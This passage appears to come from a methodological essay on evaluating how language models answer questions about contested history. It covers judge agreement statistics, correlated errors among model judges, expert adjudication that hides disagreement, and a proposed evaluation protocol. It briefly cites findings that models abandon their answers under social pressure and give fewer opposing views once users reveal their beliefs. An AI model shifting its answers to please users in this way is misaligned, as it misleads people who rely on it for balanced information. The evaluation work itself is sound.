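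| Does it present one claimant as settled fact? | 97.0% | about 92% | 0.60 |
| Which of the three levels does it belong to? | 79.1% | about 47% | 0.61 |

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, as it did for the textbook coders, and the chance figures here can be calculated from the other two columns. The judges' 97.0% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.60 because both found very few answers that presented one claimant as settled fact. If they had labelled answers at random at the same rates, they would still have agreed about 92% of the time.

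Despite the 97.0% agreement, the judges therefore disagreed a good deal about the answers that matter most. Based on the same figures, they agreed on a little under half of the answers that at least one of them flagged. The overall rate of 4.6% may still be about right if the judges' errors balance out, but one judge's verdict on a particular answer is not reliable.

On the full scale, about four in five disagreements between the judges were over whether an answer was partial or contested. They disagreed in this way on roughly one answer in six. Some answers fit both codes, such as "Marconi usually gets the credit, but Popov and Tesla did similar work and historians still argue about who came first." This is partial because it names a main claimant and two rivals, and contested because it describes a live argument. The 34.9% to 60.5% split between the two codes is therefore much less certain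 than the finding that most answers acknowledged a dispute, and the researchers treat the full scale as exploratory.

Better judges might not fix this. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used a three-level scale for whether models abandon their answers under pressure, and its model judge and a human annotator also disagreed mostly near the middle level. Two people coded the same 30 items, and even on the simpler question of whether the model had given way, their kappa was only 0.395, slightly lower than the judge's agreement with either of them. When people disagree this much, the scale needs a clearer dividing line between levels. The judges in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* likewise agreed less on exact grades than on whether an answer passed.

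### When judges make the same mistakes

Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label the relationship between pairs of sentences, and counted an error whenever a model differed from the majority of 100 people. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly:

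*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may have been defensible minority readings. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

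Stronger models still tend to make the same errors as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models, including these three, raised the number of independent votes the panel was equivalent to from about 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority verdict from 90.0% to 91.5%. A majority of just GPT, Claude and Grok was still more accurate, at 93.3%.

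Using judges from different developers is still sensible because no model has to grade its own answers, but it protects much less against mistakes the models share. If most of their training text presents one account of July 1914 as settled, several judges could mark down an answer for disputing it, and their agreement would make the mark seem more reliable than it is.

### Settling expert disagreement with a single label

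Evaluators can check model judges against human experts, but they can lose much of what the experts know by forcing them to agree. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, an evaluation company, builds judges from expert panels. Two experts label each answer independently, and a senior expert settles any disagreement. When reasonable experts disagree deeply, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. Each answer ends up with one label that the company treats as correct and uses to calibrate and test its judge.

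This works well for some questions, such as whether a government controls a news outlet. Expert guidance also seems to help. The judge built with it agreed with the experts about which sources were poor (a kappa of 0.79) far more than the judges that two coding agents built without it (0.03 and 0.30).

When an interpretation is contested, however, the procedure removes the disagreement the test is supposed to detect. Suppose an answer states as fact that Russia's partial mobilisation was a cover for a full one. McMeekin would probably pass it and Krumeich would probably fail it. If the senior expert passes it, the label becomes "pass". A judge that learns to pass such answers will appear to agree perfectly with the experts, while a judge that reports a dispute will be marked wrong.

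A judge can therefore score high against settled labels even when the experts disagreed substantially. The judge scored 0.86 out of 1 against the final labels on whether news answers were politically neutral, but the experts' agreement before adjudication, corrected for chance, was 0.72. Their agreement on the direction of any political lean was 0.65, just below the company's minimum. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that single labels hide ambiguity that may be meaningful, and they plan to record it in future. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) likewise treats experts' disagreement as something researchers should study, not as an error to remove.

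Evaluators can let raters mark every option they consider reasonable instead of making them choose one. A historian who thinks the sentence about Marconi could be either partial or contested would mark both. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared the two approaches for choosing which of five models should judge toxic comments. The judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen after allowing for several reasonable ratings. Toxicity is a different subject, but forcing a rater who accepts two answers to choose one creates the same problem in history.

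### A minimum protocol

Evaluators should ask each question in the languages of the main parties to the dispute and in at least one language with no obvious stake in it. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) did the first of these, asking about the Aegean islands in Turkish and Greek, for example, and then translated the answers into English before coding them. Translation makes grading easier but can alter the loaded words a historian would want to check, so someone who reads the original language should review a sample.

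Evaluators should also ask each question in several wordings. One should be open, because a model is more likely to mention a rival account if the question names it. Others can name two accounts or state the user's belief, since models include fewer opposing views when users reveal their own. Evaluators should report scores for the open wording separately, because it is closest to what a curious student would ask.

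Five runs of three wordings in three languages would produce 45 answers per question, or 2,700 for a test of 60 questions. Answers to the same question tend to share the same faults, so they are not independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that counting every judge's vote as independent made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28% of comparisons where counting each item once did not. Evaluators should therefore compare models question by question, and publish the range across languages and wordings alongside the average.

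Evaluators should also check that answers are complete before scoring them. In the inventions study, GLM-5.1 at its default settings used so much of its output limit on reasoning that only about 23% of its answers were complete. The researchers fixed this by switching reasoning off. Raising the limit would be better where possible, because a model may handle disputes differently without reasoning.

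At least two judges from different developers should grade the answers, and no judge should grade its own answers. It is safest to ask them narrow questions, such as whether an answer mentions Fischer, and to calculate broader scores from their replies.

Finally, historians with opposed views should mark a sample of answers without seeing each other's marks. Part of the sample should be answers the judges disagreed on, since *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that models disagree most on texts that also divide people. The rest should be random, to catch mistakes that the judges share. Evaluators should keep both sets of marks and compare the judges with each historian separately. *Whose Gold?* (2026) takes this approach with different groups of annotators and finds large disagreements on individual items, which a ranking of only a few models can hide.

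The random part has to be fairly large to reveal a biased judge. Suppose that in 100 answers a judge agrees with only the first historian 20 times and only the second 10 times. An unbiased judge would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. With 200 answers and a split of 40 to 20, the chance falls to about one in 70. If the judge leans towards one historian, evaluators should publish the models' scores calculated from each historian's marks.
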